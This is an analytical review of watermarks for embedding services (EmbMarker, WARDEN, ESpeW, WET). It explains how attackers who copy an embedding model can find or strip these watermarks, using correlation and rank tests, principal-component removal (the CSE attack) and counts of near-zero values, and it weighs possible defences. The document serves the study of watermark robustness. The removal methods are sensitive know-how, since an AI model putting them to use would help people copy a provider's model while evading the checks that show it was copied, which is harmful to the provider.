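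The correlation result roughly matches the 1/√k bound, under which at least one correlation must exceed 0.4 up to k = 6 if the sources are uncorrelated. But Shetty describes the matrix as similar to the one in WET, which draws its weights at random between 0 and 1. With weights this uneven, the largest correlation typically stays above 0.4 until k reaches about 17, if the sources are uncorrelated and equally variable. Shetty's boundary of 5 is therefore probably where the strongest correlations disappear, rather than where every pair falls below 0.4.

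The scale of the columns may explain the importance result better than redundancy does. Shetty's explanation is that the added dimensions capture the information in the originals, which then become redundant, but redundancy alone doesn't determine which columns receive the weight. In WET's matrix, the k weights for each new dimension add up to 1, so they average 1/k. Rounding leaves tiny errors in the equation between an added dimension and its sources, and regression software can use these errors by giving the two sides large weights that almost cancel. If the added dimension gets a weight of 1,000, its sources get about −1,000/k each. At k = 3 these weights are of similar size, but at k = 25 the added dimension's weight is 25 times as large as a typical source's.

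If this is right, the plots partly reflect how the provider scaled the weights. Standardising the columns would reduce the ratio at k = 25 from about 25 to about 5. The same scaling leaves a simpler clue, because an average of many columns varies less than the columns it combines. At k = 25, an added dimension would typically have less than a quarter of the spread of its sources, so an attacker could find it by sorting the columns by standard deviation. A provider could remove this clue by multiplying each added column by a constant.

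### Could a larger k have worked?

A larger k could not have hidden these dimensions from an attacker who tests all the columns together, because the rank test works at any k. The conflict between Shetty's two tests therefore matters less than it appears to. Without the importance test, k = 25 would have looked fairly safe, but the attacker could still have counted the added dimensions.

Shetty notes that reverse-engineering WET's transformation becomes harder as k grows, because the number of combinations to search is on the order of nᵏ, where n is the number of original dimensions. For n = 1,536 and k = 5, this is about 8.5 × 10¹⁵ combinations. Added dimensions lack this protection because the original dimensions are also in the table, so the attacker can fit one regression per column instead of searching through combinations of sources.

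The rank test alone does not show which column in an equation is the added one, but an attacker who guesses that the provider used only positive weights can identify it. Solving the equation for the added dimension gives only positive weights, whereas solving it for any of the sources gives some negative ones. The provider could prevent this by choosing the signs at random, though the equation would still be visible.

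### How strong is the evidence?

The evidence is thin because the experiment was a preliminary study that led Shetty to another design. The plots cover only one dataset. Shetty chose the threshold of 0.4 and doesn't show how often unwatermarked dimensions exceed it. Shetty also gives no detection or false-alarm rates, so it is unclear how many added dimensions an attacker would find or how many original ones they would delete by mistake. Finally, Shetty knew which dimensions were added, and seeing that two known groups differ is easier than finding the groups in the first place.

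The thesis also doesn't test whether verification still works after an attacker deletes the suspicious dimensions and trains a copy on the rest. Deleting every added dimension would remove the watermark completely. The attacker could also delete some original dimensions by mistake without making the copy much less useful, although *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* found that losing dimensions hurts retrieval and similarity tasks more than classification.

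Missing an added dimension could harm the attacker more. Shetty's WET experiments used 250 marked texts for verification. Over that many texts, unrelated columns rarely have a correlation above 0.2, so a single surviving added dimension that had a correlation of 0.5 with the values the provider expects could be enough to identify the copy. The provider would still have to rule out ordinary causes, such as text length, that could produce a similar correlation in an innocent model.

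These gaps matter mostly for predicting how a less exact design would perform. They affect the main conclusion less, because linear algebra already shows that exact weighted sums are detectable.

### Possible repairs

Shetty did not test any repair to the added dimensions, so what follows is reasoning, apart from the measurements it mentions.

If the provider added random noise that varied as much as the weighted sum itself, the other columns would explain only half the variation in the added dimension. The noise would weaken verification less than that figure suggests, because training averages out noise that the copying model can't predict. Suppose a copy's last layer has 2,000 inputs and the attacker fits only that layer, using the 67,349 training texts in SST2. The remaining error would be about 17% of the weighted sum's spread, so the copy would learn a much less noisy version of the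 watermark than the one in the embeddings the attacker bought.

The attacker could use the same effect by running the regression on the copy's own output. In this example, the share of variation explained by the other columns could rise from 50% to about 97%. That may not stand out if the copy's other columns are also highly predictable. The test would also need a last layer with more inputs than the embedding has columns, since otherwise many columns would depend on one another anyway.

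Noise also creates a new risk. If the provider draws fresh noise for every request, an attacker can submit the same text twice and see which positions change. The provider could instead seed the noise with the text, but then the attacker could add a comma and look for positions that change far more than the rest. The same comparison would work against pseudo-random filling, so that filling stays hidden only if the attacker doesn't choose texts to expose it.

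Shetty did test noise on WET, but the attacker added it, and to every dimension. At the lowest noise level, the difference in cosine similarity fell to between 62% and 65%, while the AUC stayed at 100%. Verification can evidently tolerate some noise, but the test doesn't show how much noise would hide an added dimension.

An added dimension could be a nonlinear combination of original ones, such as the product of two. If those two are independent and centred on zero, the product has no correlation with either, and a linear regression won't find it. But an attacker can use a computer to compare every product of two dimensions with every column. For 1,536 dimensions, there are about 1.2 million such products, counting squares. Products of more dimensions would take longer to find. The attacker could then train a neural network to predict each column from the others, although genuine columns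 may be predictable too.

A more complex rule makes the watermark harder to verify. Suppose the copy reproduces each source with a correlation of 0.9. A weighted sum computed from the copy's values would also have a correlation of 0.9 with the correct result. For a product of two independent sources centred on zero, the correlation would be 0.81, and for a product of five it would be 0.59. Shetty raises a similar concern that nonlinear versions of WET might be harder to detect but might also damage the embeddings or fail to transfer. Damage is less of a concern for added dimensions because the original dimensions stay intact.

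The provider could fill the added dimensions with the output of a second, secret embedding model. A copy could learn these values because they depend on the meaning of the text, but they would not be exact functions of the original dimensions. This would avoid the direct conflict in Shetty's design, but the provider would have to run two models for every request. The attacker could still look for a group of dimensions that predict one another better than they predict the rest. The provider would also need to show that a model that wasn't copied from its own doesn't produce similar values.

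**Shortened vectors.** Shetty notes that a customer who shortens the embeddings could cut off some of the added dimensions. If a provider scattered 64 of them evenly among 1,600 positions and a customer kept the first 400, about 16 would remain. These might be harder to find because most of the exact equations would be gone. With k = 3 and sources chosen at random, an added dimension would keep all three sources only about 1.6% of the time. The provider could still verify the copy by computing the expected values from its own full embeddings, but it would have about 16 dimensions to check instead of 64.

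## Does transforming every dimension leave nothing to find?

An attacker could find the added dimensions because the customer received both the inputs and the results of the provider's rule. In WET (Watermarking EaaS with Linear Transformation), the provider replaces every original dimension with a secret weighted sum of original dimensions and returns only the sums, so the customer doesn't receive the inputs (Shetty, Xu and Lau, 2025).

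Shetty's thesis, which describes WET in more detail, argues that correlation and importance analysis cannot work against it because the original dimensions are gone. This is true of the comparison that exposed the added dimensions, since the attacker no longer has both original and added columns to compare. But the weighted sums may still carry traces of how the provider made them.

### How the provider builds the matrix

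The provider keeps its rule in a matrix T of weights, with one row for each output dimension and one column for each original dimension. To make the first row, the provider picks k positions at random, gives each a random weight between 0 and 1, and divides the weights by their total so that they add up to 1. All other positions are zero. Each later row is the row above it moved one place to the right, with the last number wrapping round to the front, a pattern that makes the matrix "circulant".

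In the main experiments, k is 25 and the output has 1,536 dimensions, like the original. The matrix has about 2.4 million entries, 38,400 of them nonzero. The provider multiplies each original embedding by T and rescales the result to length 1. WET has no trigger words, so every text gets the watermark.

Shetty gives two reasons for the circulant form. First, it uses every original dimension equally often, which matters because an attacker might exploit an uneven mixture. Second, T must be invertible for the provider to undo the transformation later, and the circulant form makes this very likely. A circulant matrix is invertible if the Fourier transform of its first row contains no zeros. Shetty's program stops if this condition fails, which never happened in the experiments.

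### A four-dimensional example

Take the original embedding [0.7, 0.1, −0.5, −0.5], which has length 1, and let k = 2. Suppose the first row of T puts a weight of 2/3 on the second dimension and 1/3 on the third:

| Output | Weight on x₁ = 0.7 | Weight on x₂ = 0.1 | Weight on x₃ = −0.5 | Weight on x₄ = −0.5 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | −0.1 |
| y₂ | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | −0.5 |
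| y₃ | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | −0.1 |
| y₄ | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The result has length 0.72, so after rescaling the customer receives [−0.14, −0.69, −0.14, 0.69]. Its cosine similarity with the original is −0.44.

The provider can still recover the original embedding exactly. Its first dimension is x₁ = −0.8y₁ + 0.4y₂ − 0.2y₃ + 1.6y₄, and the formulas for the other three use the same weights, shifted one place at a time. Applying these formulas to the rescaled embedding gives the original multiplied by 1.39, which doesn't change cosine similarity.

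Suppose a copied model has learned the watermarked embedding imperfectly and returns [−0.1, −0.7, −0.2, 0.7]. Reversing the transformation gives [0.96, 0.18, −0.66, −0.78], which has a similarity above 0.99 with the original. If an unwatermarked service instead returns the original embedding, the same reversal gives [−1.22, 0.94, 0.22, −0.14], which has a similarity of −0.51 with the original. The provider therefore tests whether its secret matrix turns the suspect's output back into the original embeddings.

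The example also shows why the weights need to differ. If both were 1/2, each output would be the average of two neighbouring dimensions, and adding [0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1] to the original embedding would change none of the outputs. The provider could not then tell the original embedding from the altered one.

### Verification and results without an attack

In general, the provider reverses the transformation with the pseudoinverse of T. If T is invertible, this is the ordinary inverse. Otherwise, including when T has more or fewer outputs than inputs, it gives the best reversal in the least-squares sense.

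Shetty's test uses 250 embeddings from the copied model and a contrast set of 250 embeddings watermarked with a different matrix. The provider applies its pseudoinverse to both sets and measures how similar each result is to the original embedding of the same text. Δcos is the difference between the two averages. In the table, the first two columns of accuracy figures come from Li and colleagues, who tested WET alongside unwatermarked embeddings, and the rest come from Shetty:

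| Dataset | Accuracy, no watermark | Accuracy, WET | Accuracy, WET (Shetty) | Δcos (Shetty) | AUC (Shetty) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 93.39% | 93.08% | 93.07% | 88.97% | 100% |
| MIND | 77.21% | 76.89% | 77.11% | 87.74% | 100% |
| AG News | 93.73% | 93.40% | 93.15% | 88.35% | 100% |
| Enron | 94.92% | 94.20% | 94.58% | 85.67% | 100% |

Of the five watermarks that Li and colleagues compared, WET had the lowest accuracy on every dataset, but the largest loss was 0.72 percentage points. *RegionMarker* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) also tested WET on SST2 and reported an accuracy of 93.39% and a Δcos of 89.57%.

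These differences in similarity are far larger than those of trigger-word schemes such as WARDEN, for which Shetty measured between 2.57% on SST2 and 14.46% on AG News. WARDEN moves an embedding slightly towards its targets, whereas WET's test compares the whole vector. In 1,536 dimensions, two unrelated vectors centred on zero usually have a similarity near 0, so a single match near 0.9 is strong evidence. Shetty found that one text in each set was enough to separate the sets, with a Δcos of at least 90% on all four datasets. With unwatermarked embeddings as the contrast set, the AUC stayed at 100% and Δcos was between 85% and 89%.

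A copy also learns the watermark very early. After 0.1% of the usual training on SST2, the copy's embeddings classified film reviews with 50.92% accuracy, about the same as guessing. Yet Δcos was already 18.79%, and the AUC was 100%. Shetty concludes that copies learn the watermark faster than the meaning of the texts. These results could also arise because embeddings often share a common direction. A copy that returned nearly the same average embedding for every text would then partly match the originals after the reversal, despite having learned almost nothing about individual texts.

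### The choice of k and the shape of the matrix

Verification worked perfectly at every k that Shetty tried, from 1 to 1,536, but the embeddings became less useful when k was large:

| k | Accuracy, SST2 | Accuracy, MIND | Accuracy, AG News | Accuracy, Enron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.23% | 77.25% | 93.45% | 94.75% |
| 25 | 93.35% | 77.21% | 93.03% | 94.75% |
| 100 | 92.89% | 76.88% | 93.00% | 94.35% |
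| 500 | 92.32% | 76.61% | 92.62% | 92.85% |
| 1,536 | 91.63% | 74.28% | 91.59% | 91.70% |

According to Shetty, the decline starts above k = 100. On MIND, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell more sharply than accuracy, from 51.36% at k = 25 to 42.96% at k = 1,536.

At k = 1, each row contains a single weight of 1, so WET gives the customer the original values in a different order. The AUC is still 100%, so much of the test's power comes from the provider's knowledge of where each dimension belongs. Correlations between columns would reveal nothing, because the columns are the originals. But an attacker who obtained one original embedding could find the right shift in at most 1,536 tries. Shetty chose k = 25 as a compromise between usefulness and the difficulty of working out the matrix.

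Shetty also compared seven ways of building the matrix. A matrix's condition number is the ratio of its largest stretch in any direction to its smallest. When it is high, reversing the transformation greatly magnifies some of the copy's errors. The ranks and condition numbers in the table below are averages over ten matrices with k = 25.

| Construction | Rank | Condition number | Δcos on SST2 |
|---|---|---|---|
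| WET's circulant matrix | 1,536 | 152 | 93.70% |
| Weights not scaled to add up to 1 | 1,536 | 216 | 93.70% |
| Equal weights | 1,536 | 213 | 96.13% |
| Adjacent positions | 1,536 | 339 | 74.31% |
| Adjacent positions and equal weights | 1,534 | 11,060 | 0.72% |
| New weights in every row | 1,535.1 | 14,266 | 23.60% |
| New positions and weights in every row | 1,535 | 51,611 | 25.02% |

Verification failed only for adjacent positions with equal weights, where the AUC on SST2 was 53.88%, close to guessing. The two constructions with new values in every row had an AUC of at least 99.96% on every dataset, despite their low Δcos.

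According to the thesis, equal weights prevent the matrix from having full rank. This held in the measurements for several values of k, but at k = 25 all ten equal-weight matrices had full rank. Equal weights also gave a higher Δcos than WET's own matrix on all four datasets. The remaining objection to them is Shetty's claim that equal weights and adjacent positions are less stealthy because an attacker could reverse-engineer them more easily.

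If the weights are equal, each is 1/k and the attacker has to find only the positions. Using adjacent positions would make them detectable with a simple correlation test. If the original dimensions were uncorrelated and had equal variance, neighbouring outputs would share 24 of their 25 sources and have a correlation of about 0.72. Outputs up to 11 places apart would have correlations above Shetty's threshold of 0.4.

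WET's matrix has a related weakness, which Shetty acknowledges. Every row is a shifted copy of the first, so an attacker who recovers one row can work out the rest. Using new weights in every row would prevent this, but it makes the reversal much less accurate.

### Do correlation and importance analysis still apply?

All 1,536 of WET's columns are weighted sums, so an attacker has no separate watermark columns to delete and must work out the weights to locate the watermark.

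Importance analysis probably helps little here. Because T is invertible, a linear regression on the watermarked columns can make exactly the same predictions as one on the originals by spreading the weight of each original dimension over many outputs. Some columns may receive larger weights, but this wouldn't separate watermarked columns from clean ones.

The rank test also finds nothing when the provider returns the original 1,536 dimensions, because a full-rank T creates no exact dependence among its outputs. It would find something if the provider returned more dimensions than it started with. Shetty tried 3,000 outputs, for which the program draws a new first row every 1,536 rows to avoid repeats. All 3,000 columns still come from 1,536 originals, so at least 1,464 would be redundant, and an attacker could detect this by counting independent columns. Shetty stayed with 1,536 because longer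 embeddings are less efficient to use.

An attacker can still analyse correlations by comparing the outputs with one another. Shetty did not test this on WET, so the claim that it is ineffective is only inferred from the attacker not having the original embeddings.

### Who can see that the vectors have changed?

An attacker with access to the original embeddings would notice the transformation immediately. Li and colleagues found that WET's watermarked embeddings had a cosine similarity of only 27–29% to the originals, while the trigger-word schemes they tested ranged from 92% for ESpeW to 98% for EmbMarker. They consider WET's distortion noticeable and think it makes the watermark less stealthy.

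Chen and colleagues found an even lower similarity, 0.01, on SST2. The difference may come from the random choice of matrix. If a model's embeddings share a common direction, a matrix will turn that direction by about the same amount for every text, but the amount will vary from matrix to matrix. This would also explain why the four datasets in Li and colleagues' test gave such similar results.

A customer who saved embeddings from before the watermark could submit one of the old texts again and find that the similarity between the old and new embeddings is far below 1. This would show that the service had changed, but a new embedding model could have the same effect. If the provider uses a model whose weights are public, and the attacker knows which model it is, the attacker can run it to compute the original embeddings. A low similarity between these and the provider's embeddings would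 be much stronger evidence of a secret transformation.

A customer who has only watermarked embeddings can't measure this similarity. They can compare watermarked texts with each other, but the results should look normal. For random vectors, WET's mixing would typically change the similarity between two texts by only a few hundredths. This estimate comes from the matrix design, and it fits the small losses in classification accuracy. Checking these similarities against a surrogate model's would probably not expose WET, because two unrelated models already disagree by more than that.

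The 27–29% figure is thus evidence about disruption for existing customers and about attackers who can obtain originals. It provides little evidence about an attacker who has only the vectors the service returns.

### A regular pattern of weak correlations

Such an attacker could look for a trace of the circulant matrix. In the four-dimensional example, suppose the original dimensions are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Outputs y₁ and y₂ both contain x₃, with weights of 1/3 and 2/3, which gives them a correlation of 0.4. The other neighbouring pairs (y₂ and y₃, y₃ and y₄, y₄ and y₁) also share one original dimension each and have the same correlation. Outputs two places apart share no original dimension, so their correlation is 0. The correlation depends only on the distance between two outputs, wrapping around from the end of the vector to the start.

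For a circulant matrix of any size, the correlation between outputs d places apart is

r(d) = Σⱼ aⱼaⱼ₊d / Σⱼ aⱼ²

where aⱼ is the weight at position j in the first row and positions wrap round at the end. The top of the fraction is zero unless two of the k chosen positions are d places apart.

With k = 25, there are 300 pairs of chosen positions and 768 possible distances. By chance, about a third of the distances would match at least one pair, and the rest would have a correlation of exactly zero. The product of two random weights between 0 and 1 averages 1/4, and the sum of 25 squared weights averages 25/3, so one matching pair gives a correlation of about 0.03. A single pair can usually give at most about 0.12. An attacker using Shetty's threshold of 0.4 would miss all of these matches.

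An attacker with enough texts could still detect the pattern in this idealised case. With 1,000 texts, the sampling error in one correlation is about 0.03, as large as the signal. But the same value recurs in 1,536 pairs of columns at almost every distance. Averaging over those pairs reduces the error to less than 0.001, so the distances with non-zero correlations would stand out. The attacker could also use them to learn about the gaps between the 25 secret positions.

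Real embeddings make the pattern harder to see because their dimensions are correlated and vary by different amounts. Takeshita and colleagues' average correlations of 0.07 and 0.09 for original dimensions are two to three times the signal of 0.03. Sums of 25 such dimensions would have accidental correlations of a similar size, which would hide the signal in any one pair. Averaging the correlations by distance might still reveal it. If the original dimensions were in no meaningful order, the accidental correlations would largely cancel, leaving an error of roughly 0.004. But a model whose neighbouring dimensions were related would produce other patterns, making the result harder to interpret.

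The provider could hide the distances by shuffling the rows of T into a secret order, so that an attacker would no longer know which pairs to average. Shuffling does not change T's rank or condition number, so verification would work just as well. WET's published algorithm does not include this step.

Raising k is a poor alternative because it makes the outputs more correlated with one another. The average correlation over all distances is about 0.012 at k = 25 and about 0.24 at k = 500. At k = 1,536, every pair of outputs has a correlation of about 0.75, so a simple test with a threshold of 0.4 would flag almost all of them. The rising correlation may also help explain why accuracy falls at high k.

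The average correlation is positive because WET uses only positive weights, and shuffling would not change this. An attacker could look for this correlation by averaging the 1,536 numbers in each embedding and measuring how much that average varies from text to text. Under the same idealised assumptions, the average varies about 1/39 as much as a typical dimension in the original embeddings and about 1/9 as much after WET. Without the original embeddings, the attacker would not know what ratio to expect from the provider's model. The provider could remove this trace by giving each weight a random sign.

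Outlier dimensions could leave a stronger trace. If one original dimension varies far more than the rest, 25 outputs will vary more than the others, and their spacing will be a mirror image of the secret positions. Based on the variance shares Parupudi measured, the affected outputs would typically vary about four times as much as the others in GPT-2 and about twice as much in E5-Mistral. In MPNet the difference would be too small to notice.

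Shuffling the rows would hide the spacing here too, though the 25 columns would still stand out.

All of these traces are calculated from WET's design, and no published experiment appears to have looked for them in its output. Shetty released the code, so a researcher could watermark one of the four datasets, average the correlations at each distance and compare the averages with those for the original embeddings. Repeating this with several secret matrices would show whether the pattern comes from WET or from the embedding model.

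## Can principal components expose a watermark that has no dimensions of its own?

They can, if many of the embeddings an attacker analyses share a watermark direction. EmbMarker, the 2023 scheme from Peng and colleagues, moves the embedding of any text with a trigger word towards one secret target embedding, without adding dimensions. The movement is too small to notice in a single column, but it is always towards the same point. Later schemes tried to reduce what marked embeddings have in common, and researchers disagree about how well they succeeded.

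### How EmbMarker marks a text

The provider counts words in a large text collection and picks 20 trigger words at random from those with a frequency between 0.5% and 1%. It also chooses the target embedding, e_t. For each text, the weight of the watermark is

Q = min(number of different trigger words in the text, m) / m

where m is 4 in the main experiments. If e_o is the original embedding, the customer receives

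e_p = [(1 − Q)e_o + Q·e_t] / ‖(1 − Q)e_o + Q·e_t‖

The division rescales the result to length 1. If a text has one trigger word, the target contributes a quarter of the weight in its embedding, and with four or more, the embedding becomes the target itself. Most marked texts contain only one trigger word. To test a suspected copy, the provider sends it texts made of four trigger words. Peng and colleagues found that this test worked even when the attacker's training data contained no text with four trigger words.

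Few texts are watermarked. When the researchers set m to 1, so that a single trigger word replaced the whole embedding with the target, about 1% of embeddings became identical to the target. This suggests that about 1% of texts contained a trigger word.

### Why one column shows almost nothing

Suppose the original embedding and the target are unrelated vectors of length 1. With one trigger word, the customer receives about 0.95 times the original plus 0.32 times the target. The target therefore contributes about 0.008 to each dimension, compared with a typical value of 0.026. That is less than a third of a dimension's ordinary variation across texts, and it affects only one text in a hundred.

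The target's contributions add up when the attacker measures all 1,536 positions together. An unmarked embedding typically measures about 0.026 along the target's direction, positive or negative, while the marked one measures 0.32, or 12 times as much. An attacker who knew the target could therefore pick out the marked texts easily. The same principle applies to real embeddings, but the task is harder because they already resemble one another and the target.

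An attacker who doesn't have the target could compute the principal components of the whole table. With 1% of texts marked, the watermark adds only about 0.1% of the embeddings' total squared length along the target's direction. In the sentence models described earlier, each of the ten largest components held about 2% of the variance on average, so the watermark's direction would rank far below them. If the attacker could assemble a set in which half the texts were marked, the watermark's share would rise to about 5%, and its direction would be among the largest components.

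Peng and colleagues plotted the first two principal components and cited the overlap between marked and unmarked texts as evidence of stealth. This calculation suggests why the texts would overlap. The plots show that the watermark is not among the two directions of greatest variance in the whole table, but an attacker can examine more directions and choose which texts to include.

### A six-text example

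Take the target [0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5] and six texts that each contain two trigger words, so that Q is 0.5:

| Text | Original embedding | Marked embedding |
|---|---|---|
| A | [0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5] | [0.71, 0.71, 0, 0] |
| B | [−0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5] | [0, 0, 0.71, 0.71] |
| C | [0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5] | [0.71, 0, 0.71, 0] |
| D | [−0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5] | [0, 0.71, 0, 0.71] |
| E | [0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5] | [0.71, 0, 0, 0.71] |
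| F | [−0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5] | [0, 0.71, 0.71, 0] |

Every column of marked values contains three zeros and three values of 0.71, so no column looks different from the others. But marking changes the similarities between texts. The cosine similarity of texts A and C rises from 0 to 0.5, which a surrogate model could reveal.

The largest principal component of the marked embeddings is the target's direction. Each embedding measures 0.71 along it, so this direction accounts for half the total squared length, and the other three account for a sixth each. To clean text A, the attacker subtracts its part along the largest component, which is 0.35 in every position. This leaves [0.35, 0.35, −0.35, −0.35], and rescaling to length 1 gives back the original embedding.

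The same operation damages the embeddings of unmarked texts. For example, the unmarked embedding [0.7, 0.1, 0.5, −0.5] has a component of 0.4 along the target's direction because of the text's meaning. Removing that component leaves an embedding with a similarity of 0.92 to the original.

### The CSE attack

Shetty and colleagues turned this idea into an attack called CSE, for Clustering, Selection and Elimination. The attacker needs a surrogate model but no clean embeddings from the provider.

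The attacker first uses K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to divide the embeddings into 20 groups of similar texts, which reduces the number of pairs to compare. SST2 has about 2.3 billion pairs of training texts, but only about 113 million are within the same group if the groups are equal in size. Clustering alone doesn't isolate the watermark, because the marked texts are spread across the groups. The number of groups made little difference to the attack, although two marked texts are more likely to share a group when there are fewer groups.

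**Selection.** Within each group, the attacker compares every pair's similarity in the provider's model with its similarity in the surrogate, Sentence-BERT. The two models use different ranges of similarity, so the attacker compares ranks instead of raw values:

D = Rank(similarity in the provider's model) − Rank(similarity in the surrogate)

Pairs with an unusually large difference are suspect. Shetty and colleagues compared the selected embeddings with the secret target and found that they were clearly closer to it than the other embeddings were.

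In the elimination step, the attacker computes the principal components of the suspect embeddings and removes the 50 largest from the purchased embeddings, one at a time. To remove a component, the attacker subtracts each embedding's projection onto it and rescales the result to length 1. The attacker then trains the copy on the cleaned embeddings.

The target lies almost entirely within the space that the 50 components span, so the attacker never has to work out which component, or which combination of them, is the target.

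### How well it worked, and what it cost

Shetty and colleagues tested copies trained on EmbMarker's embeddings with and without CSE:

| Dataset | Accuracy before → after | Δcos before → after | p-value before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 93.12% → 90.46% | 3.56% → 0.99% | below 0.001 → above 0.04 |
| MIND | 77.19% → 75.51% | 4.69% → 0.55% | below 10⁻⁶ → above 0.21 |
| AG News | 93.52% → 92.87% | 12.76% → 0.27% | below 10⁻⁹ → above 0.22 |
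| Enron | 94.61% → 95.56% | 5.93% → 0.59% | below 10⁻⁶ → above 0.62 |

The attack removed most of the evidence on all four datasets. SST2 is the weakest case, because a p-value just above 0.04 would still count as infringement under the 0.05 threshold. The result also varied with the size of the copying model. For a small version of BERT on MIND, the researchers report only that the p-value was above 0.0001, so the provider might still have identified the copy.

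Accuracy fell by up to 2.7 percentage points, but rose slightly on Enron. Shetty and colleagues suggest that spam detection may need only a few dimensions. Performance could fall more in search tasks.

An attacker who doesn't know whether the embeddings have a watermark might lose accuracy for no benefit. When the researchers applied CSE to unwatermarked embeddings, accuracy on SST2 was 87.04%, more than six points below the usual level. The loss was about 2.4 points on MIND and less than one on AG News.

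Most of the damage comes from the attacker not knowing the target embedding. When the researchers supplied it in a separate test and removed only that direction, Δcos fell to between 0% and 0.09%, with little loss of accuracy. Without it, the attacker has to remove many directions to be reasonably sure of including the right one. The researchers settled on 50, because removing too few left a detectable watermark and removing too many damaged the embeddings.

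They also found that a combination of the removed components could reproduce the target with more than 99% similarity. With 50 components, a random vector would reach only about 18%, but the target is not random. In one measurement by Wang and colleagues, clean embeddings had an average similarity of 83% to a target, so a component along their average direction would reach at least 83% on its own, even without a watermark. The last few percentage points matter most, because about 14% of the target's length remains outside the removed space at 99% similarity, and about 31% at 95%.

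### WARDEN: several targets instead of one

Shetty and colleagues proposed WARDEN as a defence in the same paper. The provider splits the trigger words into R groups and gives each group its own target embedding. If a text contains trigger words from two groups, its embedding moves towards both targets. The number of marked texts stays the same, but each target affects only about 1/R of them, so its direction accounts for less of the variation among suspect embeddings.

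Shetty argues that recovering all the targets is especially hard when they outnumber the removed components. The published tests typically use four or five targets and remove 50 components, so they don't meet that condition. In these tests, using several targets more likely helps because each direction is weaker and the selected texts may not represent every target equally. Making the targets perpendicular to each other strengthened verification further.

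The attacker can respond by removing more components. This defeated WARDEN in some of the researchers' tests, but removing many components made the embeddings much less useful.

Using several targets also raises the risk of a false accusation, because the provider tests a suspect against every target and uses the strongest result. If the tests were independent and each had a 5% chance of flagging an innocent model, the chance of at least one false flag would be 19% with four targets and 23% with five. Shetty and colleagues observed misleading p-values on unwatermarked models when R was large and recommend checking the differences in similarity as well. The provider could also divide the p-value threshold by R.

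### ESpeW: different positions in each text

Wang and colleagues designed ESpeW to avoid the shared component that CSE removes. When a text contains a trigger word, the provider finds the 20% of positions in the text's embedding with the smallest absolute values (307 of 1,536). It replaces those values with the target's values at the same positions, then rescales the embedding to length 1, which keeps the other values in the same proportions to each other.

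The positions the provider overwrites depend on the text. If it marked one position in four, it would overwrite the second position of [0.7, 0.1, −0.5, −0.5] and the fourth position of [−0.5, 0.7, −0.5, 0.1], so the two texts would receive different parts of the same target.

The marked embeddings share a common direction, which verification relies on, although Wang and colleagues describe them as having no shared components. If the positions were random and the target were unrelated to the originals, every marked embedding at a 20% share would have a similarity of about 0.2 to the target, because it would contain about a fifth of the target's squared length. That is less than the 0.32 for an EmbMarker text with one trigger word.

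The amount that principal component analysis can detect depends on the square of this similarity:

| Scheme | Similarity to the target | Share of squared length along the target |
|---|---|---|
| ESpeW, 20% of positions | 0.20 | 4% |
| EmbMarker, one trigger word | 0.32 | 10% |
| ESpeW, 50% of positions | 0.50 | 25% |

By this estimate, ESpeW is harder to find than EmbMarker at a 20% share and easier to find at 50%. Wang and colleagues saw a similar limit in practice, where ESpeW needed a share of at least 15% for reliable verification without an attack but failed against CSE when the share was large.

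### Does the choice of small values leave a trace?

Under ESpeW, the provider overwrites the values closest to zero, so a marked embedding should have fewer of them than an unmarked one. If embedding values followed a bell curve, an unmarked embedding would have about 307 values within a quarter of a standard deviation of zero, give or take about 16. A marked one would have roughly 100, mostly in dimensions where the target's own values are small. An attacker could count the near-zero values in each embedding and discard the texts with unusually low counts.

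This attack would take little effort because it needs no surrogate model and no principal components. An attacker could discard the marked 1% and train on the remaining clean embeddings. These figures are calculations from ESpeW's rule, and the gap could be less clear in models whose values don't follow a bell curve.

Wang and colleagues tested for a different trace. Within one column, the overwritten values are nearly identical, since they come from the same target and differ only through rescaling. Their attack divides each column into narrow intervals, finds the fullest one and sets the values in and around it to zero. With 100 neighbouring intervals included, the p-value remained below 10⁻⁹, although the attacked embeddings had a similarity of only 0.83 to the clean ones. With 200, the p-value rose to 0.0011 but the similarity fell to 0.65. The attack failed to remove the watermark without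 ruining the embeddings. However, it searches columns, where marked values are rare, while the near-zero gap appears in rows.

The provider can avoid the gap by choosing positions at random. Wang and colleagues describe a version seeded with a hash of the original embedding, so the same text always gets the same positions. Its embeddings were 98.7% to 99.0% similar to the originals, compared with 99.2% to 99.3% for the smallest-value rule, but it gave stronger verification after CSE, with Δcos on AG News rising from 22% to 53%. The random version therefore seems better for stealth, although the researchers recommend the smallest-value rule for preserving quality.

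### GuardEmb: a learned alteration

*GuardEmb* (Wang and Cheng, 2024) replaced the fixed target with a neural network that computes a separate alteration for each text containing a trigger word. It trained this network together with a second one, the verifier, which learns to recognise altered embeddings. Training minimises the sum of the change to the embeddings and the verifier's errors.

On copied models, the verifier's F1 score was 0.94 on MIND and 0.98 on AG News, but only 0.72 on SST2 and 0.71 on Enron. Its accuracy was above 96% on all four, but high accuracy is easy to reach when most texts have no watermark. On SST2, a verifier trained on unwatermarked embeddings reached 94.30% accuracy while finding only about 1% of the texts with trigger words. A learned alteration need not have a single direction, but the training objective does not prevent the network from learning one. The later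 comparisons of CSE did not include GuardEmb.

### Why the re-tests disagree

Three groups have since tested these schemes against CSE with 50 components removed. The last four rows of the table give the number of datasets, out of four, on which the provider could still identify the copy by each group's own standard:

| | Wang and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
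| Share of positions in ESpeW | 20% | 50% | Default |
| ESpeW's similarity to the originals | About 99% | 92–93% | About 97% |
| Targets in WARDEN | 5 | 4 | Default |
| p-value required | Below 0.001 | Below 0.05 | Below 0.05 |
| EmbMarker | 1 | 1 | Not tested |
| WARDEN | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| ESpeW | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| WET | Not tested | 4 | 4 |

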